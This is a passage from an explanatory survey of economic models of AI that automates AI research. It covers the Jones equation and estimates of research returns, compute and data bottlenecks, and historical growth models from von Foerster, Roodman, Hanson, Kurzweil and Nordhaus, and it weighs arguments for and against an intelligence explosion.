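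## Economic models of AI that automates AI research

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked both sides of the takeoff debate to write down the returns they assumed. Economists already had an equation for how research effort turns into new knowledge, and several groups have since applied it to AI research. The equation splits Good's loop into quantities that people can try to measure. The most important are how much progress extra researchers bring and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

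### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, in a study of economic growth. In Ord's notation it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the quality of software, usually measured by how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each one is. The exponents describe two kinds of diminishing returns:

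- λ (lambda) measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth rate that a fixed team can sustain falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

A fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower percentage gains. Jones argued that growth had stayed steady because technology had allowed the population, and with it the number of researchers, to grow exponentially.

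Now suppose that AI does all the research. A program that needs half as much computing power can run in twice as many copies, so the number of AI researchers is the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Solomonoff and Moravec had done the same for computer hardware. The exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, is the growth exponent. With C fixed, growth is faster than exponential when this exponent is above 1, which means λ is greater than β. Most economists express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and say that progress accelerates when r is above 1. Ord uses r for the growth exponent, so his figures are not comparable with theirs.

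r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of total research effort adds more than enough AI researchers to supply the next doubling.

The table shows an example in which λ is 0.6 and software initially improves at a continuous rate of 69% a year, which doubles its quality every year. In all three columns, AI has replaced every human researcher.

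| Years since full automation | Growth rate if β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) | Growth rate if β = 0.6 (r = 1) | Growth rate if β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 69% | 95% |
| 4 | 44% | 69% | 154% |
| 6 | 38% | 69% | 401% |
| 6.5 | 36% | 69% | 670% |

When r is 1.5, growth becomes ten times faster after about 6.5 years, and software is by then 100,000 times as efficient as at the start. If r is 0.75 instead, the machines still improve themselves, but progress slows. Good's premises are true in both cases, so they are not enough to determine whether there is an explosion.

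The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. If λ were 1.2 and β were 0.8, r would still be 1.5, but the tenfold speedup would take half as long.

### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every twelve, r is 1.5.

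In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast research effort was growing. To measure software progress, they collected studies of how much less computing power AI systems needed over time to do the same thing. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months. The cost of running language models halved about every 3.6 months, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency doubled about every six months and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

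They also cited a survey of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of the classes studied had barely become more efficient over several decades. The rapid progress seen with today's language models might therefore not continue if AI research moved to a very different kind of algorithm.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r statistically in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets two of these beside other estimates, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

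| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The range for reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's third field, is 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with anything from progress that soon fizzles out to a rapid intelligence explosion.

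The data also don't support the precision of the estimates. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision used in the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of spending. By this measure, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency tripled each year, which makes r about 0.96. But OpenAI also benefits from outside research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic inputs grew more slowly, in which case including them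 would raise the estimate.

The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible, and perhaps likely for language models. But all of that evidence comes from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing rapidly.

### From r to a speed

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) turned these estimates into a timetable. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, so their definition does not require a vertical limit.

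They averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as it is today.

This timetable depends on a surprisingly high value of λ, 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But λ is supposed to represent duplicated work, which would make progress less than twice as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, the tenfold speedup takes about three years instead of a year and a half, and it requires software to become more than 300 times as efficient. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

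On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump when AI first replaces human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI's computing power could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. That would make 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. Even if λ were only 0.6, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 63 times as fast, provided that nothing else held them back.

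Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this initial jump and how far software is from its limits. The speed and size of the explosion depend on both, as well as on r. A large jump followed by slowing progress might bring more progress in the first year than a small jump followed by acceleration.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, used another method to forecast takeoff. It estimated how long people would need, without AI, for each step from automated programming to superintelligence, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research at that stage. For example, a step that would take people ten years would take less than five months if AI made research 25 times faster. The group expected superintelligence about a year after AI could do all the programming.

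Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, points out that such a fast takeoff may depend on whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model in which programming is fully automated several years later than in *AI 2027*. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

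### Computing power for experiments

The Jones equation accounts for the fact that ideas become harder to find, but its simplest AI version assumes that researchers need only the computing power they run on. AI research also involves training models to test ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

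Ho and Whitfill show how much difference fixed computing power could make. If computing power contributes two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed while the number of researchers grows, r must be cut to a third of its estimated value. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also end up below 1.

The speed of software progress has a ceiling under the stricter assumption that researchers and experiments are complements, meaning that a shortage of one becomes harder and harder to make up with more of the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. A year of progress would still take only about 12 days, but this would be a one-time speedup, and going faster would require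 more experiments.

Eth and Davidson argue that researchers might be able to run more experiments without more chips, because better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power each experiment needs. This depends on small experiments showing what will succeed in large models. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, better algorithms won't let them run more experiments, because the largest models will grow and the necessary experiments will grow in the same proportion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive.

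Evidence also suggests that many past improvements worked only because models were growing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes whose benefits increase with the size of the training run. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If future improvements are similar, software progress will slow when computing power stops growing, no matter how many researchers there are.

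Cunningham and colleagues offer a less pessimistic explanation. Developers expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. With a fixed supply of computing power, they might look for different methods. Nobody has tested this at a leading laboratory, but Ho and Whitfill propose a smaller experiment that would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure what they discover. AI research's need for experiments is the most serious friction, since a plausible estimate of it is enough to change the forecast from an intelligence explosion to slowing progress.

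### Human tasks, training runs and data

Tasks that AI cannot do limit how much faster research as a whole can get, which makes them a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. But if the human share of the work keeps shrinking, the limit keeps rising, and the pace of automation becomes the important quantity.

Davidson and three co-authors found in a 2026 paper that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues cite this result but say data are lacking about which tasks will remain difficult. A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article made a similar complaint and suggested directly studying the obstacles to automation, such as the number of examples an AI system needs to learn a task.

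Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for the largest. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one. They can also use more efficient algorithms to reach the same ability in a shorter run, but efficiency gains used to shorten a run can't also make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either method can reduce the delay. A minimum training time would rule out infinite growth but not very rapid growth, as Ord's work on generation times shows.

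The last friction is data. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that surpass them. Developers have responded by training models on problems with checkable answers, which has worked well in mathematics and programming. AI research is fairly well suited to this method, because an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure whether it trains faster. Biology is less suited to it, because checking an answer may require a slow experiment on living cells.

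A lack of data could limit what AI systems become good at, even if it does not stop the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A system might become extremely good at designing AI while improving much more slowly at medicine.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, asked whether the loop was strong enough to accelerate without more people or computing power. Against Good, they argue that an explosion might not follow if ideas get harder to find or something blocks the feedback. In their model, strength is the product of three responses:

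1. How much software improves when research effort increases. They take this response to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year.
2. How much AI ability rises when software improves. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points.
3. How much research effort rises when AI ability does. They had almost no direct evidence on this.

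The loop sustains itself only if the seven-point gain in turn triples research effort, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had since reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At the 15% threshold, they would have been about ten times as productive.

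The reported fourfold gain is probably too high, so the loop was very likely below the threshold over that period as a whole. But 9% is an average, and each point may be worth more now than in early 2025. The paper notes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. It does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration might be brief. If two processes each use half of a system's computing power and AI can improve only one, then even reducing that process's computing needs to zero would only double the system's efficiency. Progress would speed up while AI improved that process, then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and someone observing it as it happened could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

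The acceleration might also be narrow. The loop requires only the abilities useful for improving AI, so those could advance quickly while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy did not. A machine that surpassed people only at AI research could start the loop without ever becoming Good's ultraintelligent machine.

Revenue could also help the software loop past its bottlenecks, since more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This route is slower than software improvement alone because chips take time to build. But with this added feedback, AI progress overall could still accelerate even if the software loop were slightly below the threshold for accelerating on its own.

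### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, considers it essential to distinguish between AI's capability and its efficiency, which a single number for software quality combines. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion occurs in the model only if both improve fast enough.

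If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the work is still held up by the tasks that people must do. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same computing power is spread more thinly across them. Efficiency gains work like population growth for automated researchers, whose number would otherwise be fixed.

Tadepalli calculated a version of r for each:

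- Efficiency returns are about 1.07. The amount of useful work per unit of computing power grew at a continuous rate of 92% a year, slightly faster than research labour, which grew at 86%.
- Capability returns are about 3.45. He started from the METR time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

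Both figures are above 1, the first only slightly. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37% only efficiency was too slow, in 7% only capability was too slow, and in 7% both were. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on his choice of ranges and on the model being right.

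More usefully, he found that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of more than ten, so measuring it better would do the most to settle the question within his model. A faster-rising time horizon would matter much less, because it strengthens a condition that already holds in most of the simulations.

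The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, the factor that could lower r below 1 in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. It also assumes that people always do some share of the research, however small, so it does not describe what would happen after full automation.

### More researchers or better ones

The usual model treats a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. Tadepalli illustrates the problem by pointing out that, under the Jones equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill make the same point with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Even infinitely many copies of it would arguably have little effect on the world.

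This is why Ord complains that such models describe a labour explosion. They can show that progress would accelerate, but they do not test Good's claim about machines that design better because they think better.

Cunningham and colleagues include an exchange rate between an AI's quality and the number of copies running. Older studies of how training and running costs trade off imply that one point on the capabilities index is worth about 16% to 35% more copies of the same AI. Such a rate makes sense for tasks that the weaker system can do with enough attempts, but not for a discovery it would never make.

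Tadepalli's division into tasks solves part of the problem, because no number of copies can do a task that is beyond them. But he still treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply, so a machine that chose research directions better than any human would count as a more efficient worker. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

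Including intelligence in the equation could raise or lower the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill ask whether doubling researchers' intelligence is as good as doubling their number, and say there are hardly any data on this. If intelligence matters much more than the number of researchers, the existing estimates of r are too low. But if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown much more slowly in the past, and r would be lower.

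## Whether machine intelligence would be a break in history

Models of automated research can estimate how fast software would improve, but not whether the improvement would divide history into a before and an after. "A break in history" can mean several things:

- A jump in growth: output or population starts growing many times as fast as before, and keeps doing so.
- A change of driver: machines replace people as the main source of discoveries and decisions.
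- A loss of guidance: patterns that held for a long time stop being useful for predicting what comes next.

Any of these can happen without the others. The Industrial Revolution sharply raised economic growth, but people remained in charge. The Spanish conquest of Mexico changed who governed millions of people without making the economy grow faster. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would always keep most people close to subsistence. His claim described nearly all earlier history well, but it began to fail in Britain within a few decades.

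Vinge's comparison with the rise of human life is mainly about a change in what drives progress. Since that rise was slow, the comparison gives no reason to expect rapid growth after machines take over. Vinge needed his separate argument about fast simulation to support that claim, and his argument about unknowable minds to support the claim that past experience would no longer be a guide to the future.

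A jump in growth is the easiest of the three to check against data. Christiano's four-year doubling of world output is one possible threshold. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) used a stricter threshold of more than 30% growth a year. At 30%, output doubles in about two years and eight months.

### The equation that reached infinity in November 2026

The most famous equation for accelerating growth is about people rather than machines. It appeared in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, a 1960 paper in *Science* that Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American expert on cybernetics, wrote with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot.

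Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they can communicate. A larger population could work together more effectively against nature, so its percentage growth rate might rise with its size. They wrote this as dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k), where N is the number of people. The solution is:

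N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, which is the middle of November 2026. Because k is almost 1, the population doubles each time the number of years left before t₀ halves. The typical error was about 7%.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. But the equation was serious, and its predictions held up well for a third of a century.

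| Date | Population from the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | no value | 8.3 |

For decades the real population was larger than the equation implied. *Stuart Umpleby's Website* lists a 1987 article in *Science*, "Still Ahead of Schedule", among later checks of the equation. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that the population began to fall behind around 1993. The gap then widened very quickly. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the doubling time implied by the equation fell from five years in 2016 to half a year by late 2025.

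Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026, with growth of 0.83% a year. At that rate, the population would be about 8.33 billion on the day the equation reached infinity. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 8.2 billion for July.

*Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the growth rate peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and was below 1% by 2020. The equation implies about 1.5% in 1963 and 14% in 2020. Anyone who compared only the population totals would have thought the equation was still working for thirty years after the growth rate began to fall.

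Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ended by calling for families of just over two children and discussed laws and taxes that might achieve this. The average has since come close to that, falling from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Some governments forced family size down, China's most severely, but birth rates also fell in many countries that never tried to reduce them.

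### Why population growth accelerated, and why it stopped

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration. Once one person has an idea, everyone can use it, so a larger population, with more people to have ideas, improves its technology faster. For most of history, better technology mainly fed more people instead of making them richer, and the larger population then produced more ideas. If research is proportional to population, the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is almost exactly von Foerster's result.

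Kremer tested the idea on regions that rising seas cut off from one another about 12,000 years ago. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed further by the time Europeans reached them, and they had. The combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of small Flinders Island had died out. The test is ingenious, but it covers only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

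The last link in the loop failed when people above a certain income stopped having more children as they grew richer, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Kremer adjusted his model to include it. A commenter in the online discussion *Modeling the human trajectory* thought nobody should puzzle for long over a model that fits the past and then stops working, since this seemed "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything".

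But the reason for the failure matters for machine intelligence. According to Davidson, for 10,000 years a richer economy could produce more of everything it needed to grow: workers, capital and technology. After the demographic transition, a richer economy no longer produced more workers. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, as *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* would lead one to expect if ideas get harder to find and the population does not respond to output.

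Machines could restore the loop, because people can use extra wealth to build more of them. In *1960*, the American blogger Scott Alexander (2019) suggests that AI might revive the cancelled singularity by turning money into researchers. This is the feedback Good described, set in a much longer history. The historical acceleration therefore supports an intelligence explosion only if machines can replace researchers, and population figures cannot show whether they can.

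Forecasters also can't use the old curve to predict a date, because the loop would probably run at a very different speed if it started again with machines in it. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, but a company can copy a program in minutes.

### How much ancient figures can support

World output may be a better measure than population for recent centuries, because people have become richer as well as more numerous. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that output above subsistence grew roughly in proportion to the square of population from the year 1 to 1973. Ending in 1973 makes the model look more accurate, because growth stopped following its curve at about that time.

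Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) included chance in a model of economic growth. In the model, a plague leaves the economy smaller, and a smaller economy tends to grow more slowly, so one disaster can delay growth for centuries. Forecasters who simply draw a curve treat a plague as a temporary departure from it. Roodman fitted his model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The fit was close, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions.

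The model's projections imply an almost certain explosion of output, with 2047 as the median year, and a 50% chance that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Roodman took the result as a sign that steady growth may be less stable than it looks, though he did not believe output would become infinite.

Recent growth has been slower than Roodman's model predicts. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to $74 trillion, according to figures from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman worked. That is extremely fast by medieval standards, but growth of under 4% a year is no faster than in the 1960s, when the economy was much smaller, and the model predicts that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

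The older figures are a worse problem. *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a critique by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, questions whether they show steady acceleration. One widely used set of estimates puts the world population at about 231 million in the year 1 and 268 million in the year 1000, which implies growth of 0.015% a year. If the true figure for the year 1 was half as large, growth was more than five times as fast, and if it was twice as large, the population shrank. Errors of this size are quite possible, and they make it hard to tell a smooth acceleration from long flat periods separated by jumps.

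Roodman replied that an explicit model of chance is needed because, unless someone specifies how large the errors can be, any curve fits the data, however irregular. But he admitted that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may not give more insight than an informal argument. That seems right. There is good evidence that growth is far faster now than it was 5,000 years ago, but poor evidence about how it sped up.

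### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson proposed a different description of the same history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). In his account, the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate for a very long time and then moves to a much faster one. The table gives the version he preferred, which starts with the growth of animal brains as a stand-in for progress before there was a human economy.

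| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |
| Next mode, if there is one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | unknown | 140 to 250 times (assumed) |

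The forecast in the last row comes from dividing 6.3 years by each of the earlier speedups. Hanson imagined such a mode becoming just noticeable in 2041. In his scenario, the economy would have grown by a larger factor by 2047 than in the previous two million years.

On this view, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's, superhuman machines might well cause a break, but it would be the latest in a series. The economy would jump to a new growth rate, and people could still use earlier transitions to estimate the size of the jump.

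One can check the method against the previous transition. Someone in 1700 who knew the doubling times of the first three modes and expected the next speedup to resemble the earlier ones would have forecast an economy that doubled every four to six years. Even in the fastest decades after the Second World War, the world economy took about 14 years to double. The forecast would have been about three times too fast, but far better than assuming that growth would continue at a farming pace.

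Hanson's preferred version has done less well since he published it. It treats the 6.3-year doubling as the pace the industrial economy is gradually approaching, and its figures imply that output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2020, but the actual doubling time was 19 years. His simpler version, which adds the modes together, has industry doubling every 15 years and gives a doubling time for the next mode of between about 18 days and four years.

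Small changes in method therefore change the predictions greatly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, in June 1998, Hanson expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. The abstract of the later version, quoted in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years", though it describes the evidence as only weakly suggesting this. The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. Hanson's estimates were 1976, 1996, or between 2067 and 2120, depending on what he assumed that transitions have in common.

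Hanson's modes fit the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve of von Foerster's type, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable parameters, so it would fit better in any case. It also rests on very few transitions, and the industrial one may not have been a single event, since parts of Europe had been growing richer for centuries before it.

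AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether 10,000 years of acceleration or the recent decades of steady growth are the better guide to the future. History counts against assuming that growth of 2% or 3% a year is permanent, but it cannot show that machines will end that steady growth.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil thinks machine intelligence will continue a very old trend. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he traced his law of accelerating returns back through technology to the beginnings of life. He argued that each method of computing, such as the vacuum tube or the transistor, improves quickly and then levels off, but another takes over before progress stops, so the overall trend keeps accelerating. He expected the twenty-first century to see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and dated the Singularity to 2045.

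Kurzweil nevertheless called the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history". This is compatible with a smooth curve if the rupture is in people's lives and not in the trend. Schools, laws and careers change at a roughly human pace, so a steadily accelerating technology would eventually change faster than they could. People could then no longer rely on experience as a guide, although someone who knew the curve could have predicted this.

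Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, that plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line, meaning that the gaps get proportionally shorter as the present approaches. To avoid choosing the events himself, Kurzweil combined 15 lists by different people, drawing largely on a collection by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis.

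Modis rejected the conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and later work, he first criticized the choice of milestones, which depends on what each compiler considers important. People know much more about recent events and find them easier to tell apart. Suppose a historian picks five events from the last ten years, five from the 90 years before that, five from the previous 900, and so on. The average gap is ten times as long in each older period, so the points fall near a straight line that ends in the present. A historian who used the same method in 1500 would have found that history was accelerating towards 1500.

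Combining 15 lists does not remove this bias if all 15 compilers share it. A better test would compare lists from different centuries to see whether they give the same date. Von Foerster's paper applied a similar test to population. It calculated that, with the evidence of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Population suits such a curve much better, because nobody has to decide which people are important, but the prediction still failed.

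Modis thought the milestones fit an S-shaped curve equally well, with the fastest change around now and a slowdown to follow. In 2021 he observed that no milestone comparable to the transistor or the discovery of the structure of DNA had appeared in the previous twenty years, although an exponential trend would have produced five. This test has the opposite bias and undercounts recent milestones, because people often recognise a milestone only decades later. Few people in 1967 would have ranked the first computer networking experiments with nuclear energy. The chart is too subjective to establish either an acceleration or its end.

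### Nordhaus's search for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked what the approach to a singularity would look like in ordinary statistics. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021.

Output grows at roughly the average rate of the inputs used to produce it, weighted by each input's share of costs. Suppose computing and other information inputs grow by 10% a year and everything else by 1%. If information accounts for a tenth of costs, output grows by 1.9% a year. If it accounts for nine-tenths, output grows by 9.1%.

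As information gets cheaper, its effect on growth depends on whether businesses spend a rising or a falling share of their money on it. If they can easily use it in place of workers and buildings, they will buy so much more that its share rises, and growth will keep speeding up. If they can't, its share shrinks, and the slow parts of the economy limit overall growth, however fast computers improve. The same reasoning applies to households, since people who can buy a million times as much computing still want somewhere to live.

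Nordhaus therefore looked for several signs of an approaching singularity, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and a shift in spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. He concluded that a singularity was not near, because most of these signs were absent and the rest were changing so slowly that it would still be many decades off.

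Nordhaus's method is the most useful of those described here because it uses quantities that governments already measure instead of an argument about curves. But nearly all his data come from a time when computers could do only part of a job. How easily a business can replace an accountant with a spreadsheet is a poor guide to how easily it can replace one with a machine that does everything an accountant does. The ease of substitution could change abruptly, and in Moravec's equations the figures can look normal until shortly beforehand. Nordhaus's tests can therefore show that a jump in growth has not begun, but they are weak evidence that it is far away.

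An economy in which machines can do most kinds of office and research work would settle the question. If productivity growth stayed near 2% a year for the next decade, and spending shifted towards whatever still needed people, Nordhaus's slow sectors would be limiting overall growth. If productivity instead grew by 10% or more a year, and capital's share of income rose every year, machines would be replacing the other inputs fast enough for his singularity.

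### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may transform society as much as electricity did, but they reject the idea of a sudden break. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision to adopt them, and the reorganisation of work around them. Methods can improve in months, but the later stages depend on people and institutions and usually take decades.

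Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric factory. Power stations were selling electricity in the 1880s, but American factories gained little until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the building alone. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which required new buildings, new skills and new ways of managing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be even slower wherever mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

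They also deny that people will lose control simply because machines become more capable. They think control depends on power over the world, and that people can decide how much of that power to give to machines. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

This account describes hospitals and factories well, but it applies much less to the companies that build AI. They can use a new system the day it is ready, for work that is mostly writing and testing programs. Good's loop requires only that those companies use their own systems, so machine ability could rise very far while the rest of the economy was still adapting. A capable AI might also do much of the work of fitting itself into a business, which electricity could not do.

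Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the delay comes from trust, law and real-world testing, which a more intelligent machine doesn't remove. Researchers could test this by measuring how long each new ability takes to go from first demonstration to routine use, and whether that time shrinks as the systems improve. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy if the delay stays at ten years or more while abilities rise quickly, but the comparison with electricity fails if the delay falls to months. Testing their claim about control would require measuring separately how often people actually reverse a machine's decisions, and whether they still could if its work had become too complicated to check.

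### An explosion of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, published in *Science* in 2026, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence has always been social. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence more to new ways of combining minds, such as language and institutions, than to better individual brains. They expect the next intelligence explosion to resemble a growing city of people and AI agents with different specialities, rather than a single machine.

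Some of their evidence comes from reasoning models, AI systems that work through a problem at length before answering. They report that these models do better by simulating something like an argument between several points of view, and not only by thinking for longer. They conclude that the important problem is designing institutions for societies of people and machines, with checks and balances like those people use to restrain one another.

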